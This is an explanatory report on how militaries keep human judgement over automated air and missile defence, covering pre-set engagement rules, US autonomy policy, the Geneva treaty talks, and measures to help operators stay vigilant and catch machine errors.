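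### Deciding before the attack

Besides writing engagement rules in advance, commanders can draw zones where the system may not fire by itself, choose an operating mode for each type of target, and rehearse the whole arrangement.

For example, a captain might allow automatic fire at any inbound track faster than Mach 2 and lower than 30 m, outside the lane that friendly jets use to return. No airliner and practically no fighter can fly that fast so close to the sea, so the speed condition partly replaces an identity check. Slower tracks would go to the operator, who has time to check them (about a minute for a Mach 0.9 missile in the earlier example). The rule would still fail if the track were false, as it may have been in the second Patriot shooting.

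The US Navy has built its ships' self-defence on this idea since the 1990s. Ousborne describes the first version of the Ship Self-Defense System, which linked a ship's search radars, electronic warfare equipment, close-in gun and short-range missiles through one network. Its consoles showed the operator the rules in force alongside the map and weapon status. The Navy installed a demonstration version on the landing ship USS Whidbey Island in 1993. Designers of later versions aimed to halve the reaction time of the most advanced systems then in service.

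Ousborne also explains how a ship can match its response to the strength of the evidence. When an unknown aircraft points a targeting radar at the ship, the crew can launch decoys at once but wait for a missile before taking the "essentially irrevocable" step of firing an interceptor. Pre-set rules can follow the same pattern. Launching a decoy by mistake wastes equipment and may reveal that the crew is nervous, but it rarely kills anyone, so the system can do it on weaker evidence and without the crew's approval.

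Rehearsal has limits because the errors are rare. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 friendly sorties. If commanders tested a rule with that error rate by replaying 2,000 recorded flights, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an error. They would need around 60,000 flights for a 95% chance. They would learn more from each test by adding difficult cases, such as a jet with a dead transponder descending steeply towards the battery.

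Rules also go out of date. A zone drawn in the afternoon may be wrong by midnight if plans change, as they did on the night Gettysburg fired.

### Who turns up the automation?

Since the best mode depends on what is in the sky, a system could change modes as an attack develops. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the Golden Dome missile shield, described such a scheme on 14 September 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote him as saying that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated "as the threat accelerates".

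Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and accept that people could not keep up with thousands of tracks. An orbiting interceptor can reach a rising missile only while the missile's motor is burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it close enough. In a large attack, the system would have to rule out decoys and debris and match interceptors to hundreds of launches within seconds, so nobody could approve each shot.

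They object that Guetlein described a slider without settling who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and which engagements the system may then handle on its own. An enemy might also learn what moves the slider. It could use a feint to push the system into automatic fire when the sky is full of airliners, or build up an attack slowly so that the system keeps waiting for approvals until it is too late.

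The crew at the console can change modes fastest, but it is under the most pressure and may have incomplete information. A distant headquarters knows more about friendly flights, but asking it takes time and the link may fail. Unclear authority can also prevent a defence from acting. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. The following month, an attack drone reached the Tower 22 outpost in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning, and it killed three American soldiers without anyone firing an interceptor.

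A commander facing a Mach 3 sea-skimming missile must choose the system's automation mode before the attack appears on the ship's radar, so the choice rests on intelligence, satellite warning or a raid already under way. Someone must also have the job of turning the automation down again. Otherwise, the system may still be firing by itself when the raid is over and the airspace fills with aircraft.

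By the arithmetic above, the right amount of automation depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft, so the slider should follow both. A slider that follows only the threat could be most dangerous when friendly jets return while the crew expects missiles, as in the Gettysburg case.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend Israel's Home Front Command as a model because it sends the public missile warnings within seconds, with no person involved, under rules written and rehearsed in advance. Its example supports careful preparation but offers little guidance on firing, because a false engagement can destroy an airliner, while a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

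Golden Dome's planners have time to write such rules, but they do not seem to have paid for them yet. The US Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototype space-based interceptors by 2028. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no award so far to write the rule that would connect a sensor to a shooter, rehearse it in a model or prove it in a test.

### Is control through rules still human control?

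Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, and air defence is one of the few fields with decades of practice to examine. *Meaning-less Human Control*, by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, argues that automation has already deprived the phrase of much of its meaning there. In their view, operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. Operators who lack these things are formally in charge but do little more than let the system proceed. Each country that accepts this arrangement also makes it seem more normal for the next weapon.

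Others reply that we should look for control earlier than the last few seconds. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who studied how armed forces select targets, argued in 2019 that people exercise control throughout military planning, when they choose objectives, weapons, areas and limits. In air defence, a captain who confines automatic fire to fast, low tracks outside the return lane has decided which kinds of object the ship may destroy. Soldiers have long applied decisions that someone else made earlier, as when a gunner is ordered to fire at anything that crosses a line.

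Supporters of more automation care mainly about results. If a person can complete only half of the checks in time and mistakenly stops good shots, requiring that person's involvement may lead to more deaths than it prevents. Gopalaswamy and Dant take this view of large attacks, though they want people to write the rules. Ousborne uses similar reasoning to argue for rules over real-time reactions.

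Much of the dispute is about which decision should count. Bode and Watts have the stronger argument about decisions made at the console. With a ceiling of 40%, or 22% when time is short, a veto is a weak safeguard even when the operator is attentive. But Bode and Watts studied failures, so their evidence can't establish how often operators lack real control.

Rules can give a commander real control, but only under conditions that several of the investigated crews lacked. The commander must know how the rule will affect ordinary air traffic as well as missiles. The situation must still resemble the one the rule was written for, and someone must be able to notice when it does not and withdraw the rule. Probably no one who knew the airspace over Kuwait had judged whether Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles suited it.

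The case for automation is strongest when many missiles and few friendly aircraft are in the air, and weakest in conditions like those of 2003. Automation also makes it harder to assign blame for a mistaken shot. If the operator had no realistic chance of stopping it, punishing the operator will not prevent another. Responsibility then belongs mainly with the people who chose the rules, the mode and the equipment, who may not have been present.

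### What American policy requires

US policy on such weapons is set out in a 2012 Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Its current public text, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording has not changed since 2012, according to an annotated edition by CNAS (2023), a Washington research centre.

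"Judgment" is a looser word than "control", and because the directive mentions commanders as well as operators, that judgment could include decisions made in advance. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). A system that fires unless someone vetoes it meets that definition, because it can fire without any action from the operator.

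Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Horowitz was then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, and was also one of the researchers behind the nine-country automation bias experiment. The directive requires developers to test hardware and software thoroughly, including in realistic conditions, and the armed forces to establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, people must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

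The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or saturating attacks, provided the systems fire at objects and not people. Much of air and missile defence fits that description. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave so little time, but it relies on supervision in the conditions where a veto works worst.

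Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to human judgement but criticised the Pentagon for leaving the ambiguities of the 2012 text in place. A vague standard has some advantages, since an "appropriate" level of judgement can mean human approval for engaging a slow, ambiguous aircraft and a pre-set rule for a Mach 3 missile. But a commander cannot tell from the word "appropriate" when a veto window has become too short to count as human judgement.

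On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, another Washington research centre. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the latest available.

Writers disagree about what the update should change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. That would be a substantial change for air defence, because reviewers would have to examine the software rules that link radars to launchers as closely as they examine the interceptors.

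NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the Senate's defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that the bill did not define that judgement. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which could in time give researchers some of the data on near misses they now lack. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, which described the rules' passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

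### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

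Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that late in the talks, at about two in the morning, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks the result gives Moscow and Washington a veto over any future binding rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

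Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

JURIST cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Read literally, that definition includes an air defence system in automatic mode whenever its operator does not intervene. Stop Killer Robots is especially concerned about weapons that target people, whereas interceptors are meant for missiles and aircraft. A treaty could therefore restrict weapons that target people and leave missile defence largely unrestricted. But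 a rule that depends on the intended target would not have protected the Tornado's crew, because the system had classified their aircraft as a missile.

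## Which measures help the people on watch?

A rule requiring human judgement achieves little if the operator is inattentive or misinformed. In the earlier example, an operator with an 8.6-second veto window stopped only 22% of wrongful engagements. Commanders and designers can help operators notice mistakes, judge them correctly and act in time, but most remedies require more people or time, or cause more false alarms.

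### Shorter turns and rest breaks

The vigilance decrement sets in early, so an obvious remedy is to relieve operators sooner. Suppose their detection rate roughly follows Teichner's average, falling from 95% to 90% over the first 15 minutes and to 85% by the 35th minute, where it stays. An operator would miss 13.6% of signals over a two-hour turn but only 8.3% over a 20-minute one. The shorter turn would prevent almost 40% of the misses, provided operators recover fully between turns.

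Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested recovery with 266 students who watched for ovals that appeared slightly further than usual from the centre of a screen. After nearly two minutes, some students rested for about the same time, some switched to watching for a letter, and the others carried on. Everyone then did the original task for another 53 seconds. The table gives their sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

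| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Watching for a letter | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| No interruption | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Only the students who rested got better at telling the ovals apart. In a second experiment, with 521 students, performance was also best after rest and worst without any interruption. But the final test in the first experiment took less than a minute, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. The students also saw an oval every 1.2 seconds, and almost one in five was a target.

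Other experiments on breaks had mixed results. *Short Intervention during Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* found that a rest and a change of task both preserved accuracy. In *Face matching in a long task*, neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk kept people accurate at matching faces.

Airports have tried to apply this research. European rules let security officers inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, then require them to take a 10-minute break or do another job. In *Why stop after 20 minutes*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave screeners a 60-minute simulated task and found no decline in performance, with or without breaks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) reported a four-month field study in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. CASRA (2023), a Swiss research centre that Schwaninger chairs, concluded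 that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration wanes.

These results come from professionals, which makes them more relevant than most experiments on students. But a screener always has another bag to inspect, whereas an air defence operator may have nothing to decide for hours. The airport findings therefore apply better to busy watches than to quiet ones.

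Working 20-minute turns with 10-minute breaks requires three people for every two consoles and 72 handovers a day at each console. Every handover risks losing information, and on Gettysburg a new watch had taken over while the friendly jets were returning. Lieutenant Connor Keating of the US Navy, writing in CIMSEC's *Concepts of Operation* in August 2026, argues that a ship can't keep its whole crew at battle stations through days of missile and drone threats. He wants to preserve continuity at key watch stations. A crew could rotate people and preserve continuity by replacing one person at a time and postponing changes while friendly aircraft are landing.

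### Second tasks and interruptions

Giving a bored operator something else to do costs less than finding a replacement. In the four-hour drone study, Kelley and colleagues tested two remedies on a second day. One group of soldiers had to keep a drone's camera pointed at a target while they watched the map. Another wore a visor that shone bright blue-green light for five minutes before the watch and again during the break, and a third group had neither remedy.

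In the quiet condition, accuracy seemed to change differently in the three groups, but no individual comparison remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Two groups had five members and the third had ten. With groups this small, a simple comparison of averages would probably miss any effect smaller than about one and a half standard deviations, so the study neither supports the remedies nor rules them out.

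Interruptions have also had mixed results. *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) describes an experiment by St. John and Risser in which people watched a screen for 45 minutes. Whenever they missed a target, they heard a ring tone or had to reorder a string of spoken digits in their heads. Either interruption reduced misses by about 30%. French and colleagues then interrupted 16 people at random times while they watched two simulated street cameras for suspicious behaviour, and found no benefit.

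The second experiment was small and used a different task, but the timing of the interruptions may also explain the difference. An air defence system can't wait for a missed attack before it alerts the operator, because if it had detected the attack, it would announce it. It would have to detect inattention in some other way.

Researchers also dispute whether briefly switching mental tasks is enough to maintain attention. In *Brief and rare mental breaks keep you focused*, Ariga and Lleras asked people to remember some digits during a watch. Performance declined steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end of the watch, but not among those who recalled them occasionally during it. Helton and Russell (2012) challenged the idea in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*. In *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues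 (2016) reported benefits from both rest and a different, demanding task.

A second task can also make an operator miss an attack. In St. John and Risser's experiment, the digit tasks made it harder to detect a target when one was on the screen. A task that keeps the operator's eyes on the air picture, such as confirming that known friendly aircraft are answering IFF queries, would be safer.

Higher stakes may help too. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that the prospect of a large loss reduced the decline in vigilance most reliably, especially among people who had practised the task for ten minutes. An air defence crew has far more than money to lose, though an attack may seem unlikely on a quiet night. But threatening to punish crews for missed attacks would encourage them to fire on weaker evidence.

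### Planting false attacks

Airport software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the weapon was a test. Buser and colleagues' simulation confirmed that the frequency of targets shifts screeners' response criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Simulated tracks could similarly make attacks seem less rare to an air defence crew.

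In the earlier example where a missed attack was 100 times as bad as a false alarm, one track in 1,000 was hostile. An operator using the best criterion detected 44% of attackers and reported 1.6% of harmless tracks. If planted attacks make one track in 100 hostile and the operator adjusts fully, the operator detects 84% of attackers but also reports 16% of harmless tracks. The operator is no better at telling attackers from airliners. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a report only starts a check, but they are dangerous if a report leads directly to a shot.

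A crew that sees planted tracks on a live console might fire at one, or dismiss a real attack as a test. A baggage screener can hold a bag until the software reveals whether the threat was planted, but a crew with 8.6 seconds to act can't wait. The software would have to keep planted tracks from reaching the weapons and remove them as soon as a real threat appeared.

Practising before the watch avoids these dangers. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for deciding that a target was present when targets became rare again. A crew could fight a brief simulated raid on a training console before taking over. It is uncertain whether the effect would last through a six-hour watch.

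Test signals would also give air defence forces data they badly need. A battery that planted five simulated attacks a day would have 150 results after a month, enough to estimate a detection rate of 85% to within about six percentage points.

### Revealing when the machine is wrong

People become complacent partly because they rarely see the machine fail. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated process-control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. In the veto example, training that raised the chance of noticing a mistake from 50% to 70% would raise the share of wrongful engagements stopped within 8.6 seconds from 22% to 31%.

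Patriot crews could train in exercises where the computer occasionally labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. Instructors would have to show such errors far more often than they really occur, because a crew could otherwise train for years without seeing one. They should also tell crews the true error rate, or the crews may learn to reject the computer's correct advice.

Operators also need to know when to doubt a particular recommendation. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its current confidence level. Pilots with the updated information stalled significantly less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. But faults in a badly built track will also affect any confidence figure calculated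 from it.

A display of sensor health could reveal some of these faults. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Gettysburg investigators' finding of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the Link 16 data network were working. A light showing only whether the equipment has power might not have helped, because the IFF faults were intermittent. According to TWZ, they included outdated IFF information on the display and replies that the system failed to match with other sensor data.

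A better test would check whether the system receives IFF replies from aircraft the crew already knows to be friendly. In the earlier invented example, a working system received replies from 95% of friendly aircraft and a faulty one from 20%. If replies fail independently, a working system would miss the replies from three known friendly aircraft about once in 8,000 times, and the faulty one about half the time. Software could therefore warn the crew after only three aircraft.

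Alarms can also show how likely they are to be right. Of the 1,098 "hostile" labels from the 99% accurate classifier, only 99 were on real attackers. If the system marked 80 of those attackers and 40 harmless tracks as "likely hostile", and the rest as "possibly hostile", two thirds of the stronger alarms would be right, compared with 2% of the weaker ones. Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between a tracking task and a monitoring task without necessarily adding to their load. But the weaker alarms would include 19 attackers, so a busy crew that ignored those alarms would miss almost a fifth of the attackers the classifier had detected.

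### Changing the automation with the workload

Adaptive automation gives tasks to the machine when the operator is overloaded and returns some of them when the operator has too little to do. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the effect of returning a task in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they were poor at catching the routine's failures. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

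A Patriot crew could do something similar by classifying tracks manually for ten minutes in every hour, using a copy of the radar picture if the real one is too important to hand over. This would take up some of the crew's attention but require no extra staff. The experiment used a machine that failed often, so the benefit may be smaller with one that rarely fails.

Shifting work to the machine during an attack is harder. Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft proposed in 2009 that a naval crew should decide in advance which tasks its combat system may take over for which kinds of track. The operator could then deal with an ambiguous aircraft while the computer handled obvious missiles. Without such rules, a system that changes its own mode could confuse the crew during an attack. In the second Patriot shooting of 2003, the crew made the launchers ready while the system was still in automatic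 mode.

### Monitoring the operator

An adaptive system needs to detect when the operator is overloaded or inattentive. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Kelley and colleagues cite research in which an EEG measure of workload correlated at −0.68 with performance on demanding tasks. That is a strong relationship for this kind of measure, but it leaves more than half of the variation in performance unexplained.

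The study's own results were weaker. Frontal theta, a slow brain rhythm, averaged 0.855 in the busy condition and 0.849 in the quiet one, on a logarithmic scale. The difference was statistically significant, but soldiers varied so much that a single threshold for everyone would identify the right condition only about 56% of the time. Comparing each soldier with their own normal level should work better. But the difference was also the opposite of earlier findings, so a designer could not be sure whether to look for a rise or a fall in theta.

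Even a much better monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks the operator once a minute, detects 80% of inattentive minutes and wrongly flags 10% of attentive ones. If the operator is inattentive 5% of the time, the monitor will give about 14 correct warnings and 34 false ones in a six-hour watch. Operators would probably tolerate a gentle prompt at that rate, but nobody should let such a monitor switch the weapons to automatic fire.

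An eye tracker can show whether an operator looked at a track's height or IFF reply, but not whether the operator understood them. It may be most useful after an exercise, when instructors want to know whether somebody who approved a shot had looked at the evidence. When a system fires and nobody uses the veto, it could also add what the operator looked at to a record that would otherwise lack it.

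### Preparing for hurried decisions

The Navy's TADMUS display helped experienced teams respond to threats in time, but officers mostly used the parts they could read quickly. A version for fast missiles should therefore show the strongest evidence against a track's label beside that label. For example, "Labelled missile, but on a friendly return route" takes about two seconds to read. A full list of evidence is more useful for a slow, ambiguous aircraft.

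Drills affect how crews use such warnings. The students in the doorway experiment who shot a third of the people on their own side had learned to expect an enemy almost every time. An air defence exercise in which nearly every fast track is an attacker could teach crews to expect the same. Instructors should include airliners with unusual flight paths, jets with broken transponders and attackers that look harmless at first. They should also score a correct decision to hold fire as highly as a successful interception, or crews will learn to favour firing.

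Someone on watch must also be willing to object. Airlines teach this through crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and teaches junior members to challenge a captain. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of such training and found that it generally improved knowledge and behaviour, but they couldn't establish whether it made flying safer.

A missile crew needs a very short way to challenge a decision to fire. The US Navy already has a codeword for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Air Force Times reports that commanders saw the danger too late for the call to prevent the Gettysburg shootdown. Crews could practise a rule that anyone may say the word and the person at the firing key automatically stops at once. Mistaken objections would prevent some interceptions, so commanders might suspend the rule for tracks too fast to be aircraft.

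### What the US Navy has changed since 2024

The Navy has concentrated on software and training. It has spent more than $55 million addressing Aegis faults and started 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation, a Navy officer told TWZ. In April, Taylor (2026) reported in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* that the service could now observe combat systems during operations and send improvements to ships faster than before. Faster repairs address a direct cause of the Gettysburg shootdown, but each new version also changes a system the crew had learned.

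The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which trains the Navy's tactics instructors, expects to graduate about 145 of them in 2026, up from 84 in 2015, according to the U.S. Navy's *SMWDC Hosts Former Commanders, including Vice Chief of Naval Operations* (2026). The centre is also setting common standards for people on watch and collecting data on how individuals, teams and ships perform. CIMSEC's *RDML Wilson Marks on Sharpening the Surface Force* describes a model that would give each watchstander a numerical proficiency score.

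Measuring individuals could show who needs practice, but individual skill does not replace coordination between units, which was much of what failed on Gettysburg. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The air wing's air defence briefing for that night lacked full approval and did not reach every unit involved. One official wished the ships had trained together for longer than two days.

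The Navy has published accounts of its activities and spending, but they don't measure whether crews now make fewer mistakes. The public version of the investigation also redacts many of its conclusions. The Navy faced a similar problem after two fatal collisions in 2017. It greatly increased ship-driving training, but GAO's *Navy Readiness* found that it had not arranged a full evaluation of the changes. Senior officials said it could take 16 years or more to know whether the plans had made commanding officers better at driving ships.

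Counting accidents would be just as slow for air defence. If the risk stayed at one wrongful engagement in 200 attacks, the fleet would have a 37% chance of having none in the next 200. The Navy would need about 600 attacks without one to be reasonably confident that the risk had fallen. It could learn much sooner by planting faults in exercises and recording how many crews notice them, how long they take, and how quickly an order to cease fire reaches the person at the key.

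### AI decision aids

Artificial intelligence could help by combining evidence that operators have no time to collect. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought software that would fuse radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts could support human approval, human supervision or fully automated work.

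Such delays matter little if a high-flying weapon is minutes away. Against the Mach 3 sea-skimmer, a two-second delay would leave the operator 6.6 of the 8.6 seconds, which is how long the expert aircrew needed to decide. A five-second delay would leave 3.6 seconds. An aid for a ship's crew would therefore have to run on the ship and prepare much of its answer before the missile appeared.

Companies must show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing systems, but that wouldn't show that it improves an operator's decisions. A language model's suggestions did not speed people up in the simulated site defence described earlier. In the pathology experiment, people in a hurry gave AI advice more weight, even when it was wrong. Newer models may give much better advice.

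Suppliers tend to present the problem as one of trust. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). He expects people to move from approving actions to starting a process that runs without them. But greater trust helps only if the system is reliable, and Hiatt's company has an interest in selling such systems.

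The operator also has a new task, judging whether a confidence score is accurate. In the base-rate example, the same "hostile" label was right 99% of the time during a raid and 9% of the time on a quiet day. A system whose confidence scores were calibrated on exercises full of attacks could therefore display 99% on a quiet day, when the true figure was 9%. Fusion can also create false agreement, because an aid may count one faulty radar track as three pieces of evidence if the track has entered three databases. The aid should trace each fact to its original sensor and update its confidence for current conditions, because an operator can't do either in a few seconds.

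### Ranking the measures

This ranking considers how directly and consistently the evidence supports each measure, not how large its benefit might be.

| Rank | Measure | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rest breaks and shorter turns | Large experiments and tests with working screeners | Conflicting results, and little on quiet watches |
| 2 | Displays of track history and conflicting evidence | Simulator test with eight expert naval teams | Few teams, and no clear effect on wrongful engagements |
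| 3 | Current confidence for each recommendation | Simulator test with 30 instructor pilots | A bad track can produce false confidence |
| 4 | Periods of manual work | Controlled flight simulation | The automation failed unusually often |
| 5 | Machine failures in training | Experiment with 24 people | Reduced complacency without removing it |
| 6 | Graded alarms | Laboratory dual-task experiment | Crews may ignore weaker alarms |
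| 7 | Test signals | Research on screening and rare targets | More false alarms, and risks on a live console |
| 8 | Training to challenge decisions | Reviews of airline training | Unproven effect on accidents |
| 9 | Drills with ambiguous tracks | Student shooting experiments | Indirect evidence |
| 10 | Second tasks and interruptions | Several small experiments | Conflicting results |
| 11 | Brain monitoring | Correlations with workload and performance | Many errors for individual operators |
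| 12 | AI decision aids | Tests of advice on other tasks | Mixed results, and a new checking task |

Sensor-health warnings are hard to place in this order because the case for them rests on an accident and a calculation rather than an experiment. They may still deserve to be funded first. Gettysburg's crew needed to know that the ship's IFF was unreliable, and being better rested would not have given them that information.
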